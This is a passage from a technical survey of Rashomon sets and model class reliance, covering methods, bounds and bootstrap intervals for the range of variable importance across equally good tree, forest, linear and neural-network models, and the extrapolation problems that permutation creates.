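Heile and colleagues compared the running times for trees of depth five with a tolerance of 3%. These are some of their results:

| Data set | Observations | Columns | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
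|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 seconds | 365 seconds | 1 second |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 seconds | 683 seconds | 1 second |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | Did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | Did not finish | Did not finish | 40 minutes |

"Did not finish" means the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. TreeFARMS was faster than SORTD on the taxi and diabetes data, which have many observations and few columns, so SORTD's speed advantage in its own tests does not hold on every dataset.

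PRAXIS found nearly all the good trees wherever an exact list was available for comparison. Heile and colleagues tested it on 22 data sets, each resampled five times, with two leaf penalties. With the larger penalty, PRAXIS found every good tree on 20 of the data sets. With the smaller one, the lowest average was 98.4% of the good trees. They conclude that the missing trees are unlikely to change the results of later analyses.

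This is convincing for averages over the set, but less so for the ends of a range, which can depend on a single tree. If PRAXIS finds a good tree that ignores a variable, good prediction does not require that variable. But even if every tree it finds uses the variable, a tree it missed might not. Heile and colleagues prove that raising the limit by a large enough factor recovers all the missing trees. The factor depends on how far the fast method's subtrees are from the best ones, which an analyst generally cannot know without solving the exact problem.

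Other approximate methods can miss far more. On the churn and electricity data, an earlier method, RESPLIT, returned no tree within the tolerance, while PRAXIS found over a million trees better than RESPLIT's best. Refitting trees to resampled data, as many analysts might do, also found few or none of the good trees. A range based on a few dozen refitted models may therefore be much too narrow.

### Random forests

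A random forest may contain hundreds of trees, and nobody can list all the forests that predict well. *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (Smith, Mansilla and Goulding, 2020) presents a method, RF-MCR, that starts with one forest as the reference model and rebuilds it to rely on a variable as much or as little as possible without changing its predictions on the data. Reliance here is the difference between switched and ordinary loss, so 0 means no reliance. RF-MCR has two steps.

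The first step uses surrogate splits. A surrogate is a split on another variable that divides the observations in the same way. Suppose that in one branch of a tree, every flat larger than 60 square metres has at least three rooms and every smaller flat has fewer. The tree can then split on either floor area or number of rooms without changing its predictions for these flats. To find the upper end of the range for floor area, the program splits on floor area wherever that is a surrogate for the existing split. To find the lower end, it replaces splits on floor area with surrogates wherever it can.

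The second step swaps whole trees. The program groups trees that make the same prediction for every observation, even if their splits differ. Suppose three trees in a group have reliances on floor area of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. The program replaces all three with copies of the 0.05 tree to find the upper end of the range, and with copies of the 0 tree to find the lower end.

Neither step changes any prediction on the data, so each rebuilt forest has the same loss as the reference and counts as good even with a tolerance of zero. Its reliance is therefore that of a good model, so the computed range cannot be wider than the true range.

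But the estimated range can be too narrow, because the program considers only forests in which each tree matches its counterpart in the reference forest. Other good forests may contain trees that predict differently but whose combined votes are just as accurate. Smith and colleagues argue that the estimate approaches the true end as the number of trees grows, because every possible tree eventually appears in the forest. This argument covers replacements for individual trees, but not forests in which the errors of different trees offset each other. In their experiments, the estimates settled after a moderate number of trees, which shows that they are stable but not that they have reached the true ends.

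The method is fast. For a forest of K trees and N observations, its running time grows in proportion to K × N × log N, so 10,000 observations take about 13 times as long as 1,000. It also works for classification, which the kernel method of Fisher and colleagues does not cover.

Unlike an ordinary random forest, which trains each tree on a different bootstrap sample, RF-MCR requires the analyst to train every tree in the reference forest on the same observations, so the randomness comes only from the variables available at each split. The program must also check every variable at every split to record the surrogates.

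Another limitation is that the method is best suited to tolerances near zero. Smith and colleagues can relax the second step by grouping trees whose predictions are only similar, but the first step still requires exact surrogates because they could not link inexact ones to a particular tolerance. They also ran the method with a larger tolerance on the court data that Fisher and colleagues had analysed.

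### Testing the forest method

Smith and colleagues first tested RF-MCR on 1,000 artificial cases for which they knew the true range. The outcome is 1 if exactly one of the variables A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. A third variable, C, is a copy of B. A model that uses A and either B or C predicts perfectly, while a model without A does no better than guessing.

Reliance here is the drop in accuracy after a variable's values are scrambled. Every perfect model must use A, and scrambling it lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, so the range for A is a single value, 50 points. A perfect model can use B and ignore C or the reverse, so both have a range of 0 to 50 points. RF-MCR recovered all of these values. Ordinary permutation importance gave one number per variable, which depended on how the forest had divided its splits between B and C.

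The test shows that the method works when variables are exact copies. This is the easiest case for it, because any question about B has a perfect surrogate in C. When two variables are only strongly correlated, exact surrogates are rarer, so the method relies more on swapping trees.

The Wisconsin breast cancer data are a more realistic example. The task is to use measurements of cell nuclei to predict whether a tumour is malignant, and many of the measurements carry overlapping information. The forest classified 95.7% of tumours correctly. Almost all variables had wide ranges, and for each of these RF-MCR found an equally accurate forest that did not rely on it. A few variables had narrow ranges close to zero, so they contributed little in any of the forests.

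As with X1 and X2 in data set B, this does not mean that a good model can drop all the measurements at once. Smith and colleagues left the search for the smallest sufficient sets of variables to future work.

An experiment without the tree swaps measured how much each step contributes. Surrogate splits alone accounted for between 1% and 15% of the increase from the reference forest's importance to the upper end, and between 2% and 100% of the decrease to the lower end. The swaps produced the rest, so most of the increase depends on which trees the reference forest contains. The estimate depends on the fitting algorithm, although the definition of model class reliance does not.

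### Several model classes at once

Analysts often try several kinds of model and keep the most accurate one, so a range computed for trees alone covers only some of the models they considered. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) search for good models across several classes at once: two kinds of decision tree, boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and penalised linear models.

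They vary the settings of each training procedure, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty. In their experiments, they drew 8,000 combinations of settings for each procedure, up to 48,000 in total. Training a model for every combination takes a lot of computation, so their algorithm trains some and predicts the loss of the others, with a margin of error for each. It then chooses the next combination to train by how much the result would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best and which others are within 5% of it. On average over nine data sets, it identified the good combinations more accurately than random trials or ordinary tuning, which searches only for the best model.

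Ewald and colleagues compared the permutation importance of variables in these models and in the trees listed by TreeFARMS. On the court data, the good models included 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 ordinary decision trees, along with some from each of the other classes. In most of the TreeFARMS trees, one yes-or-no variable about prior offences was either the most important or nearly irrelevant. In most models from the mixed set, it was 25% to 60% as important as the model's top variable.

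The classes also differed in accuracy, and on the breast cancer data and a data set about cars, no decision tree was accurate enough to enter the mixed set. The best model overall sets a stricter benchmark than the best tree, so even an exact range for trees can come from models that an analyst who considered other classes would reject.

Like the range for forests, a range from the mixed set can be too narrow. The procedure produces only one model for each combination of settings, although many others in the same class may predict just as well.

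### Neural networks

For neural networks, researchers rely on searching and sampling. The obvious method is to train many networks from different starting values, but each run takes a lot of computation, and the networks may not differ much in the variables they use.

Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, avoid retraining by adding a layer in front of a trained network. The layer alters the inputs before they reach the network, and each setting of the layer that keeps the loss within the tolerance counts as another good model. Because the original model stays unchanged, the method does not require a particular kind of model.

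*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) describes a sampler that searches for a small number of good models whose explanations differ as much as possible. On an artificial problem and five real data sets, it produced a range of explanations similar to or wider than that of exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. A sample cannot have a wider range than the complete set it comes from, so where the range was wider, the sampler must have reached models that TreeFARMS, which lists only sparse trees, does not consider.

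In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) add small layers to a trained network to rescale and shift its internal signals. They then use an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most successful settings, to find versions that are equally accurate but make different predictions. On three sets of images, including chest X-rays, this gave about as much variety as retraining, with less computation. However, two networks that make different predictions may still rely equally on a variable, because they may disagree on difficult cases for other reasons.

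Some methods use networks with a more readable structure. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) approximates the set of good models for networks that classify images by comparing image parts with learned examples. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) concerns networks that first predict concepts a person can understand and then use only these for the final answer. It measures the variety in a collection of good networks by counting the concepts that are among the most influential in at least one of the networks. Model class reliance addresses a similar question about variables.

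### What remains out of reach

None of these methods can certify the upper end of the range for a neural network. Li and colleagues state in a theorem that a sampled set is always a subset of the full set of good models, so a network the search missed may rely on the variable more than any it found. To rule this out, the γ search would need a lower bound on a minimisation over the whole class, and nobody has a practical way to compute one for large networks.

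For very flexible networks, the upper end of the range may be infinite. Suppose no flat in the sample has an area of 40 square metres and six rooms. Switching floor areas between flats can create such a flat, but the ordinary loss does not depend on what a model predicts for it. A sufficiently flexible network could predict a price of 250,000 euros or 250 billion for it without changing its predictions for the real flats. With squared error and no limit on the predictions, the network's reliance on floor area can therefore be arbitrarily large. A meaningful upper end requires a restriction on the class of models, such as the cap that Fisher and colleagues put on kernel models.

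Forests and boosted trees have no certified upper end either, because the methods above only find examples of good models. For single trees, the obstacle is size. At depth seven, SORTD did not finish within 150 hours on the data sets that Heile and colleagues tried, while PRAXIS took 11 seconds but could not guarantee a complete list. Finding even one best tree is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case, so faster programs will handle larger trees but probably not remove the limit.

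The lower end is often easier to bound, even for neural networks. If a network trained without the variable has a loss within the tolerance, the lower end is at most 1. If its loss is too high, the lower end may still be at most 1, because a better training run might have brought the loss within the tolerance.

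## What a sample can say about the true range

The methods in the last two sections compute a range from one sample. Even a program that finds both ends exactly would give a different range on another sample from the same population. A lender who wants to draw conclusions about loan applicants in general needs to know how far the sample range may be from the population range.

### Two sources of error

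Sampling error can make a good model look bad or a bad model look good. Suppose the lender accepts classifiers with an error rate of up to 22%. A classifier that is wrong for 21% of all applicants may be wrong for 23% of those in the sample, and the sample range then leaves out its reliance. A classifier with a true error rate of 23% may be included because its error rate in the sample is 22% or lower.

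The estimate of a model's reliance on the variable can also be wrong, because the ordinary and switched losses are both estimated from the sample. Searching for extremes makes this error worse. If thousands of models have similar true reliance, the highest estimate among them is probably too high.

Fisher and colleagues bound the two errors separately and then combine the bounds. As before, the analyst must fix the reference model and the model class in advance.

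### An outer bound on the range

Theorem 4 in the paper limits how far the population range can extend beyond the sample range. For the upper end it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

population MCR+(ε) ≤ sample MCR+(ε_out) + margin

The analyst chooses an accepted probability of error δ, such as 0.05. The enlarged tolerance ε_out allows for mistakes about which models are good, and the margin for mistakes about how much those models rely on the variable. For the lower end of the range, the analyst uses the same enlarged tolerance and subtracts the margin.

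The theorem places three conditions on the models at the two ends of the population range:

- The loss on any single observation, switched or not, lies between 0 and a known maximum.
- On any single observation, the model's loss differs from the reference model's by at most a known amount.
- In any sample, the average ordinary loss is at least a known positive number b, and the average switched loss is at most a known maximum.

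Squared error meets the first condition if outcomes and predictions stay within a known range. Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing b by fitting a very flexible model and taking half, or some other fraction, of its cross-validated loss.

The proof for the upper end uses the good model with the highest reliance in the population. This model is unknown, but it does not depend on the sample, so results for a single fixed model apply to it.

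1. In the population, this model's loss exceeds the reference model's by at most ε. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. It implies that the excess in the sample is at most ε_out, except with probability δ/3.
2. The model then belongs to the sample's Rashomon set for the enlarged tolerance, so its sample reliance cannot be above the upper end of that set.
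3. Its ordinary and switched losses in the sample are both close to their population values, except with probability δ/3 for each. Its population reliance is therefore at most its sample reliance plus the margin.
4. The three probabilities of failure add up to δ.

The theorem does not require a limit on how flexible the model class is. A more flexible class contains more models that fit the sample well, which widens the sample range and loosens the bound. With ε set to zero and a slightly larger allowance for error, the same argument gives an interval for the reliance of the best model in the class, even though the analyst does not know which model that is.

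### Why the outer bound is too wide to use

If all losses lie between 0 and 1, as they do when the loss counts errors, the two corrections are

ε_out = ε + 2·√(ln(3/δ) ÷ 2n)

margin = 1/b − (1 − √(ln(6/δ) ÷ n)) ÷ (b + √(ln(6/δ) ÷ 2n))

The term 1/b is the highest reliance that the conditions allow. The fraction after it is the same ratio with the possible sampling errors subtracted from its numerator and added to its denominator. The error allowed for the switched loss is larger by a factor of √2, because n observations form only n/2 separate pairs.

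The table gives both corrections for δ = 0.05 and b = 0.1. The last column shows the margin when reliance is defined as the difference between the two losses. The theorem does not need the third condition in that case.

| Observations | Added to the tolerance | Margin on the ratio | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 3.75 | 0.118 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 1.53 | 0.037 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.53 | 0.012 |
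| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.004 |

Suppose the lender's reference model has an error rate of 20% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. With 1,000 loans, the enlarged set includes every classifier that gets up to 31% of the sample wrong. If the highest reliance in that set is 2, the theorem only guarantees that no good model has a population reliance above 5.75. Reducing that margin of 3.75 to 0.1 would take about three million loans.

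Fisher and colleagues call the intervals "impractically large" and attribute their size to the weak assumptions behind them. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution within the limits. If two classifiers disagree on a tenth of all applicants, their losses differ only on that tenth, so the average difference over 1,000 loans has a standard error of about 0.01. The theorem does not use this information, so it still adds 0.09 to the tolerance. The margin on the ratio also allows for the worst case, a model with an ordinary loss of 0.1 and a switched loss of 1, however unlikely.

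### An inner bound, and a limit on the class

An analyst cannot tell from the outer bound whether the sample range is too wide. The model at the upper end of the range may fit the sample well only because it overfits, or the sample may overstate that model's reliance on the variable more than any other model's. To rule out both, the analyst has to control the errors of all models in the class at once, which is possible only if the class is not too complex.

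Fisher and colleagues measure the richness of a model class by its covering number, which is the size of its smallest cover. A cover is a set of stand-in models such that, for every model in the class and every possible distribution of the data, some stand-in has a loss that differs from the model's by at most r in average absolute value. A finite class covers itself, so its covering number is at most the number of models in it.

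Theorem 5 uses this number to bound the largest error in reliance over the whole class. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for each stand-in, and the proof adds up the probabilities that these bounds fail. For any other model, the error in the loss is at most 2r larger than the error for its stand-in. The proof gets the 2r by applying the cover to an equal mixture of the sample and the population, which is why the stand-ins have to work for every distribution. The bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number, so even a very large class can have a small error if the sample is large enough.

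This bound, mentioned earlier, applies to models trained on the same data used to estimate their reliance. If the model class is simple enough for the sample size, an analyst can estimate such a model's reliance without holding out observations.

Theorem 6 then gives the inner bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

population MCR+(ε) ≥ sample MCR+(ε_in) − margin

Here ε_in is smaller than ε, so that with high probability every model that meets this stricter tolerance in the sample is truly good. The margin comes from Theorem 5, and the corresponding statement for the lower end adds it. If ε_in is negative, a model has to beat the reference model to qualify, though the reference model always stays in the set.

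For decision trees, the inner bound is even weaker than the outer one. As counted earlier, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees for 20 columns and a depth of four. With 1,000 loans and δ = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.02 shrinks by 0.31, to −0.29. A tree would have to beat the reference model by 29 percentage points, which is impossible because the reference model is wrong only 20% of the time, so only the reference model remains. With a million loans, the tolerance shrinks by 0.01, which leaves a usable set.

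By Theorem 4, the sample range is unlikely to be much too narrow if enlarging the tolerance to ε_out barely changes it and the margin is small. By Theorem 6, the range is unlikely to be much too wide if shrinking the tolerance to ε_in barely changes it. (The paper's comment on Theorem 6 uses "underestimate" for the upper end, but the inequality implies "overestimate".) As the sample grows, both tolerances approach ε and the margins approach zero. Fisher and colleagues therefore use the theorems to justify the sample range as an estimate, and use another method for intervals.

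The effect of an error in the tolerance depends on the problem. In the running example, moving the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the upper end by only 0.05 in data set A, but by 0.68 in data set B, where the two variables are highly correlated. Wide ranges caused by redundant variables are therefore likely to be the hardest to estimate.

### Intervals for any property of good models

The idea behind Theorem 4 is not specific to reliance. Proposition 7 applies it to any property that the analyst can compute exactly from a model, such as the size of a coefficient or the risk that the model assigns to a particular applicant. The analyst enlarges the tolerance to

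ε′ = ε + 2B·√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

where B is the largest possible difference between a good model's loss and the reference model's on one observation. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the property among all models within ε′ of the reference in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the values for all truly good models.

The proof depends on only two of the truly good models, the ones with the lowest and highest values of the property. Every other truly good model has a value between theirs, so the enlarged set covers the true range if it contains both. Each of the two is missing from the set with probability at most δ/2. No margin for estimation error is needed because the property is known exactly for any given model. The result therefore doesn't apply to reliance or the variance of a model's predictions, which also depend on the population distribution.

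A rejected applicant might ask whether another equally good model would have approved the loan. With 1,000 loans, δ = 0.05 and a loss that counts errors, the lender adds 0.086 to the tolerance and finds the lowest risk that any classifier within this larger tolerance gives the applicant. If that risk is above the cut-off for approval, the lender can say with 95% confidence that no good model in the class would have approved the loan.

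Coker, Rudin and King use the term "hacking interval" for the range of results a researcher could get by choosing among defensible analyses. If an analysis counts as defensible when its loss is below a limit, the hacking interval is the range of a property over a Rashomon set. As Fisher and colleagues note, Coker, Rudin and King also show that the profile likelihood interval mentioned earlier, with its tolerance of 1.92 ÷ n, has the same form.

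Unlike that classical interval, Proposition 7 does not require a correct probability model or a large sample, and it covers the whole set of good models instead of a single true one. However, its tolerance shrinks much more slowly as the sample grows. With 100 times as many observations, the classical tolerance falls to a hundredth of its size, but the amount Proposition 7 adds falls only to a tenth.

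Once the analyst sets the tolerance, Proposition 7 also turns a question about the population into an optimisation over the models that predict well on the sample. Fisher and colleagues suggest that approximate optimisation could give approximate intervals for neural networks and random forests, for which few other methods exist.

### Bootstrap intervals

Fisher and colleagues compute practical intervals with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement. The analyst trains the reference model on one part of the data and keeps it fixed, then draws 500 bootstrap samples from the other part and computes both ends of the range in each. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

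A simulation tests whether this interval contains the reliance of the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome, even if the model class does not contain that relationship. Fisher and colleagues created a population of 20,000 observations with

Y = X1 + 2·X2 − c·(X1² + X2²) + noise

The values of c ranged from 0 to 0.5. Because the models were all linear, a larger c made the class a worse match for the formula. The noise had the same variance as the rest of the formula, and the tolerance was 10% of that variance. The samples had 400 or 800 observations, of which 200 or 300 were used to train the reference model.

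The comparison method also used 500 bootstrap samples, but it trained one linear model on part of each sample and used the rest to measure how much that model relied on the variable. Its interval shows how much the result of one fitting procedure varies and doesn't account for any other models that predict well.

The range-based intervals contained the true reliance at least 95% of the time for c up to 0.3, where the standard intervals were starting to fall below that rate. For c of 0.4 or more, both methods fell below it. The range-based intervals were about two to four times as wide as the standard ones, partly because they have to cover a range rather than a single number.

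Most of the failures occurred because no good linear model had the same reliance as the true relationship. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because when the model class is wrong, more data narrow the interval around a wrong value. In every scenario, at least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals contained the population range. Bootstrap intervals therefore account for sampling error but not for an unsuitable model class.

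This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case with two variables and a model class for which both ends of the range can be computed exactly. Fisher and colleagues do not prove that bootstrap intervals have the right coverage in general. They use the same procedure, with more flexible models, to study a risk score from the criminal courts.

### How unstable a range can be

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* shows how much the set of good models can change between samples. The experiment used sparse decision trees and one artificial data set with 124 observations. Across 500 bootstrap samples of that data set, the number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand.

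The range of reliance on one variable, X2, varied enough between resamples that the same method could lead to opposite conclusions. The paper defines reliance here as a difference, so 0 means no reliance. In one resample the range was −0.1 to 0.33, which implies that a tree can predict well without relying on X2. In another it was 0.33 to 0.36, which implies that every tree that predicts well relies on it.

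Part of this instability may come from the benchmark. The paper measures the tolerance from the best tree in each resample, so a single tree that happens to fit very well can exclude thousands of others. Fisher and colleagues remove this source of variation by holding the reference model fixed while they resample. Even then, 124 observations provide little evidence about which trees are good. A bootstrap interval would show this instability, but in a case like this it would probably be too wide to settle whether X2 matters.

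### From a range to a distribution

The paper's alternative is to report a distribution of importance over good models and resamples. An analyst computes the Rashomon importance distribution in five steps:

1. Draw many bootstrap samples from the data.
2. In each one, find all the models within the tolerance of the best.
3. Measure how much each of these models relies on the variable in that sample.
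4. For every possible value k, compute the share of the sample's good models whose reliance is at most k. This gives one curve per sample.
5. Average the curves.

The average curve gives the probability that reliance is at most k, and the analyst can read a mean, a median or an interval from it. Each resample has equal weight, however many good models it has. Suppose three resamples give these counts:

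| Resample | Good models | Models that rely on the variable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Second | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Third | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |

Under this distribution, the probability of any reliance is 60%, the average of the three shares. Pooling all the models would give 33%, because the third resample would contribute the most models. A model that is good in many resamples is counted in each of them, so the result gives more weight to models whose accuracy does not depend on a few observations.

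Estimating any given point of the curve to within t, with probability 1 − δ, takes ln(2/δ) ÷ (2t²) resamples. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738. The error here is the distance from the curve that infinitely many resamples of the same data would give, so more resampling cannot make up for a sample that is small or unrepresentative.

A second theorem connects the curve to the process that generated the data, but only under the strong assumption that if the good models' losses are distributed almost like those of the true process, their importance values are too. The paper argues in its supplement that this is realistic for linear and additive models, among others. The assumption fails when one variable is an exact copy of another, because a model that uses the copy has the same loss as one that uses the original but doesn't rely on the original. The theorem is therefore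 least secure when variables are redundant, which is one of the main reasons for computing a range.

### How the distribution performed

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* tests its method on four artificial processes with 28 variables in total, some of which have no influence on the outcome. The method separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones in all four processes. Four of the other methods did too, including ordinary permutation importance in random forests, so this test does little to distinguish the method from them.

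A harder test is whether an interval from one data set contains a variable's importance in the true process, measured on 500 new data sets. Each interval covered most of the estimated values and left out outliers. The intervals from the distribution contained the true value about 95% of the time. Each competing method shown almost always missed it for at least one variable. Most of these methods also used 500 resamples but fitted only one model to each, which suggests that resampling alone does not replace looking at all good models.

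The third test compared intervals from 50 independent data sets per process. It measured the overlap between two intervals as the length they shared divided by the length they covered together. In the processes with noise, the median overlap was 0.69 for the new method and below 0.55 for model class reliance. However, this comparison used the plain sample range rather than the bootstrap interval that Fisher and colleagues recommend.

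The paper then applies the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors. The task is to distinguish the half of the cells with high levels of HIV RNA from the half with low levels, using 100 measurements of gene activity and DNA packaging. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance is above zero. Nobody had previously linked it to HIV. Three other highly ranked genes have known links to the virus, which supports the method but does not confirm the new finding.

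The range for LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of the resamples, so almost every resample had a good tree that does not rely on the gene. This is compatible with the paper's own result that most good trees use the gene, but it contradicts the paper's description of that result as evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. The paper treats the ranges that include zero as a weakness of model class reliance, which could not show whether the gene matters. But the lower end of the range shows that good prediction usually does not require the gene. The share of good trees that use the gene may still be the more useful figure for a laboratory deciding which gene to study first.

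### What the distribution gives up

A distribution, unlike the two ends of a range, depends on how the analyst counts models. Each decision tree counts once, even though two trees that make the same splits in a different order may make identical predictions. A variable therefore gains weight if it appears in trees that can be rearranged in many ways. For linear models, the method uses volume in the space of coefficients, which is also a choice about how to count.

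The method also requires the complete set of good models, or at least its volume, for every resample. When the method was published in 2023, this requirement limited it to decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models. The γ search does not require the complete set.

Averaging also gives rare models little weight, by design. If one good tree in 10,000 ignores a variable, the distribution of that variable's importance barely changes, but the lower end of its range falls to zero. An analyst who wants a stable summary may prefer the average, but a lender who must know whether any acceptable model avoids a contested variable needs to find the rare tree.

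### Confidence sets for the good models themselves

Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, bound the Rashomon set instead of a variable's importance. They construct two sets from the data. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the inner set contains only good models and the outer set contains all the good models. Both statements hold for every tolerance at once, so the analyst can look at several tolerances without weakening the guarantee.

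The method applies to linear regression with normally distributed noise. A "model" here is a list of variables whose coefficients the analyst still has to estimate by least squares. In the main version, the variables have a fixed order and model m uses the first m of them. Its risk is the expected squared error of its fitted values, which in suitable units is

risk = m + total strength of the omitted components

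Each component is the part of a variable that the earlier ones do not contain. A strength of 1 means that including the component removes exactly as much error as estimating its coefficient adds.

Cui and Yang first find all the strengths that are compatible with the data. A model belongs to the inner set if it is good for all of these strengths, and to the outer set if it is good for at least one. Suppose there are three components. The second has a strength of 4, the data are compatible with any strength between 0 and 6 for the third, and the tolerance is 25% of the lowest risk.

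| Strength of the third component | Risk of model 1 | Risk of model 2 | Risk of model 3 | Good models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Model 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Models 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Model 3 |

Model 1 is never good, so the outer set contains only models 2 and 3. The inner set is empty because neither model is good for every possible strength. The analyst has still learned that every good model includes the second variable. This is similar to finding a lower end above 1, although the sets don't show how much the models rely on the variable.

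The outer and inner sets bound the true set of models, much as Theorems 4 and 6 bound the true range of reliance. They can be more precise because Cui and Yang use the exact distribution of the estimates under normal noise instead of an inequality that holds for any bounded loss, but they apply to far fewer problems. More data may not remove all of the remaining imprecision. For another version of the method, which allows any combination of components, Cui and Yang show that the uncertainty about very weak components does not disappear relative to the noise. The guarantee still holds, but the inner set can then be small and the outer set large.

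*Post-Reduction Inference for Confidence Sets of Models* (Battey, García Rasines and Tang, 2025) constructs a set of models meant to contain the true one, assuming that the true model uses only a few of the available variables. In the simplest version, the analyst tests every small group of variables against the model with all of them and keeps each group that the test does not reject. The set can be empty if no small model fits the data. A Rashomon set, by contrast, can include models that are useful but false, and it always contains at least the reference model when the class includes it.

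In genomics there may be thousands of variables and only a few hundred people, so the analyst has to narrow down the variables first. If the analyst uses the same data for this step and for the tests, the larger model fits too well and the tests reject the true model too often. Using separate parts of the data for the two steps avoids this. Battey and colleagues also develop tests that use the information left over after estimation. In linear regression with normal noise, the residuals can be drawn together as a single arrow. If the model is correct, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction the fit allows, so an unusual direction is evidence against the model.

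A confidence set may contain many models. Battey and colleagues describe how Cox and Battey summarised one such set in an earlier analysis. Two variables appeared in 96% and 94% of the models. Of the models without the second variable, 78% contained the same third variable, and only 1% of all the models had neither the second nor the third. These counts show that the second and third variables can largely replace each other, which would not be clear from a separate importance range for each.

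## Correlated variables, missing variables and causal readings

A larger sample gives a better estimate of the population range, but it does not solve two problems in interpreting that range. Switching a variable's values between observations can create observations that could never occur, and a variable can look important only because nobody measured another one.

### Impossible cases

Switching floor areas between flats can produce a one-room flat of 150 square metres. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of children who are retired and people who graduated from high school before they were born. A model has to extrapolate from its training data to predict outcomes for such cases. The switched loss therefore depends partly on predictions that could not be checked against real observations.

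The best-known statement of this objection is *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), which Hooker, Mentch and Zhou published as a journal article in 2021. It advises against all methods that shuffle a variable and then apply the model to the shuffled data without retraining it. In one of its experiments, two variables are strongly correlated but only the first affects the outcome. A random forest predicts by averaging nearby training observations. For a point far from all the data, the observations treated as nearby may resemble it in the second variable instead of the first. The prediction then changes with the second variable, so that variable looks more important than it is.

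Neural networks behave differently. Predictions from 100 small networks trained in the same experiment varied far more away from the data than near it.

This matters even more for a range than for a single model, because the upper end comes from the good model that does worst on the switched cases, including the impossible ones. The loss limit does not directly restrict predictions for such cases, so very flexible networks can have an infinite upper end.

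The effect also appears in data set B, where the range for X1 is 0.97 to 3.49. The predictions of the best model and the model at the upper end, 1.21·X1 − 0.21·X2, typically differ by 0.32 for real observations and by 1 after the switch. If both variables are normally distributed, about a third of the switched cases have a larger gap between X1 and X2 than 99.7% of real observations do.

Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a data set of Boston house values. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of variables and measured importance as the increase in squared error. Shuffling a zoning variable increased the error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so with that variable shuffled, the model predicted much worse than one that gives every house the average value. When they restricted the shuffle to more realistic cases, the error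 increased by only 0.72. The importance of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65, and property tax and access to highways became the most important variables. The restriction made little difference for a random forest fitted to the same data, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

### Reliance on what only one variable carries

Fisher and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in the 2019 paper. Conditional model reliance changes the switched loss so that a variable's values move only between observations that agree on all the other variables. For example, a two-room flat in the centre could receive the floor area of another two-room flat in the centre, but not that of a villa. The definition is otherwise the same as before:

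conditional model reliance = conditional switched loss ÷ ordinary loss

The conditional switch destroys only the information about the outcome that the other variables do not carry, and it produces only cases that can occur. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, age and accumulated wealth are correlated and may both predict a promotion. Conditional reliance on wealth measures how much a model relies on information in wealth that age does not provide. If a variable is independent of the others, its conditional and unconditional reliance are equal.

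The lowest and highest conditional reliance among the good models form a conditional range. It is generally closer to 1 than the ordinary range.

### Three ways to estimate it

Exact agreement on all other variables is rare in most samples, so Fisher and colleagues describe three estimators.

Weighting uses all pairs of observations but gives more weight to those where the switched case is more plausible. The weight is the probability of the floor area among flats with the same other features, divided by its probability among all flats. If 10% of one-room flats but 2% of all flats measure 30 square metres, the weight for that combination is 5. An impossible combination has a weight of zero. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows these probabilities, but they are hard to estimate with many variables. When the variables are strongly correlated, a few pairs may have most of the weight,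 which makes the estimate noisy.

Matching uses only pairs that agree exactly on the other variables. Common cases are overrepresented among these pairs. If 80% of flats have two rooms and 20% have four, 94% of the matched pairs are pairs of two-room flats. Dividing each pair's loss by the share of flats of that type restores the 80/20 split. Matching works if the other variables have few possible values. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so if these are equally common, an observation in a sample of 1,000 has one match on average. With 20 such variables, only about one observation in a thousand has any match.

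The third estimator swaps residuals between flats. The analyst predicts each flat's floor area from the other variables, and the residual is the actual area minus the predicted area. Each flat keeps its predicted area and receives another flat's residual. The method needs no matches, so it also works for continuous variables, but it assumes that the residuals are independent of the other variables. Suppose the predicted area is 160 square metres for a six-room flat and 35 for a one-room flat. A six-room flat of 110 square metres has a residual of −50, and giving that residual to the one-room flat produces an impossible area of −15 square metres.

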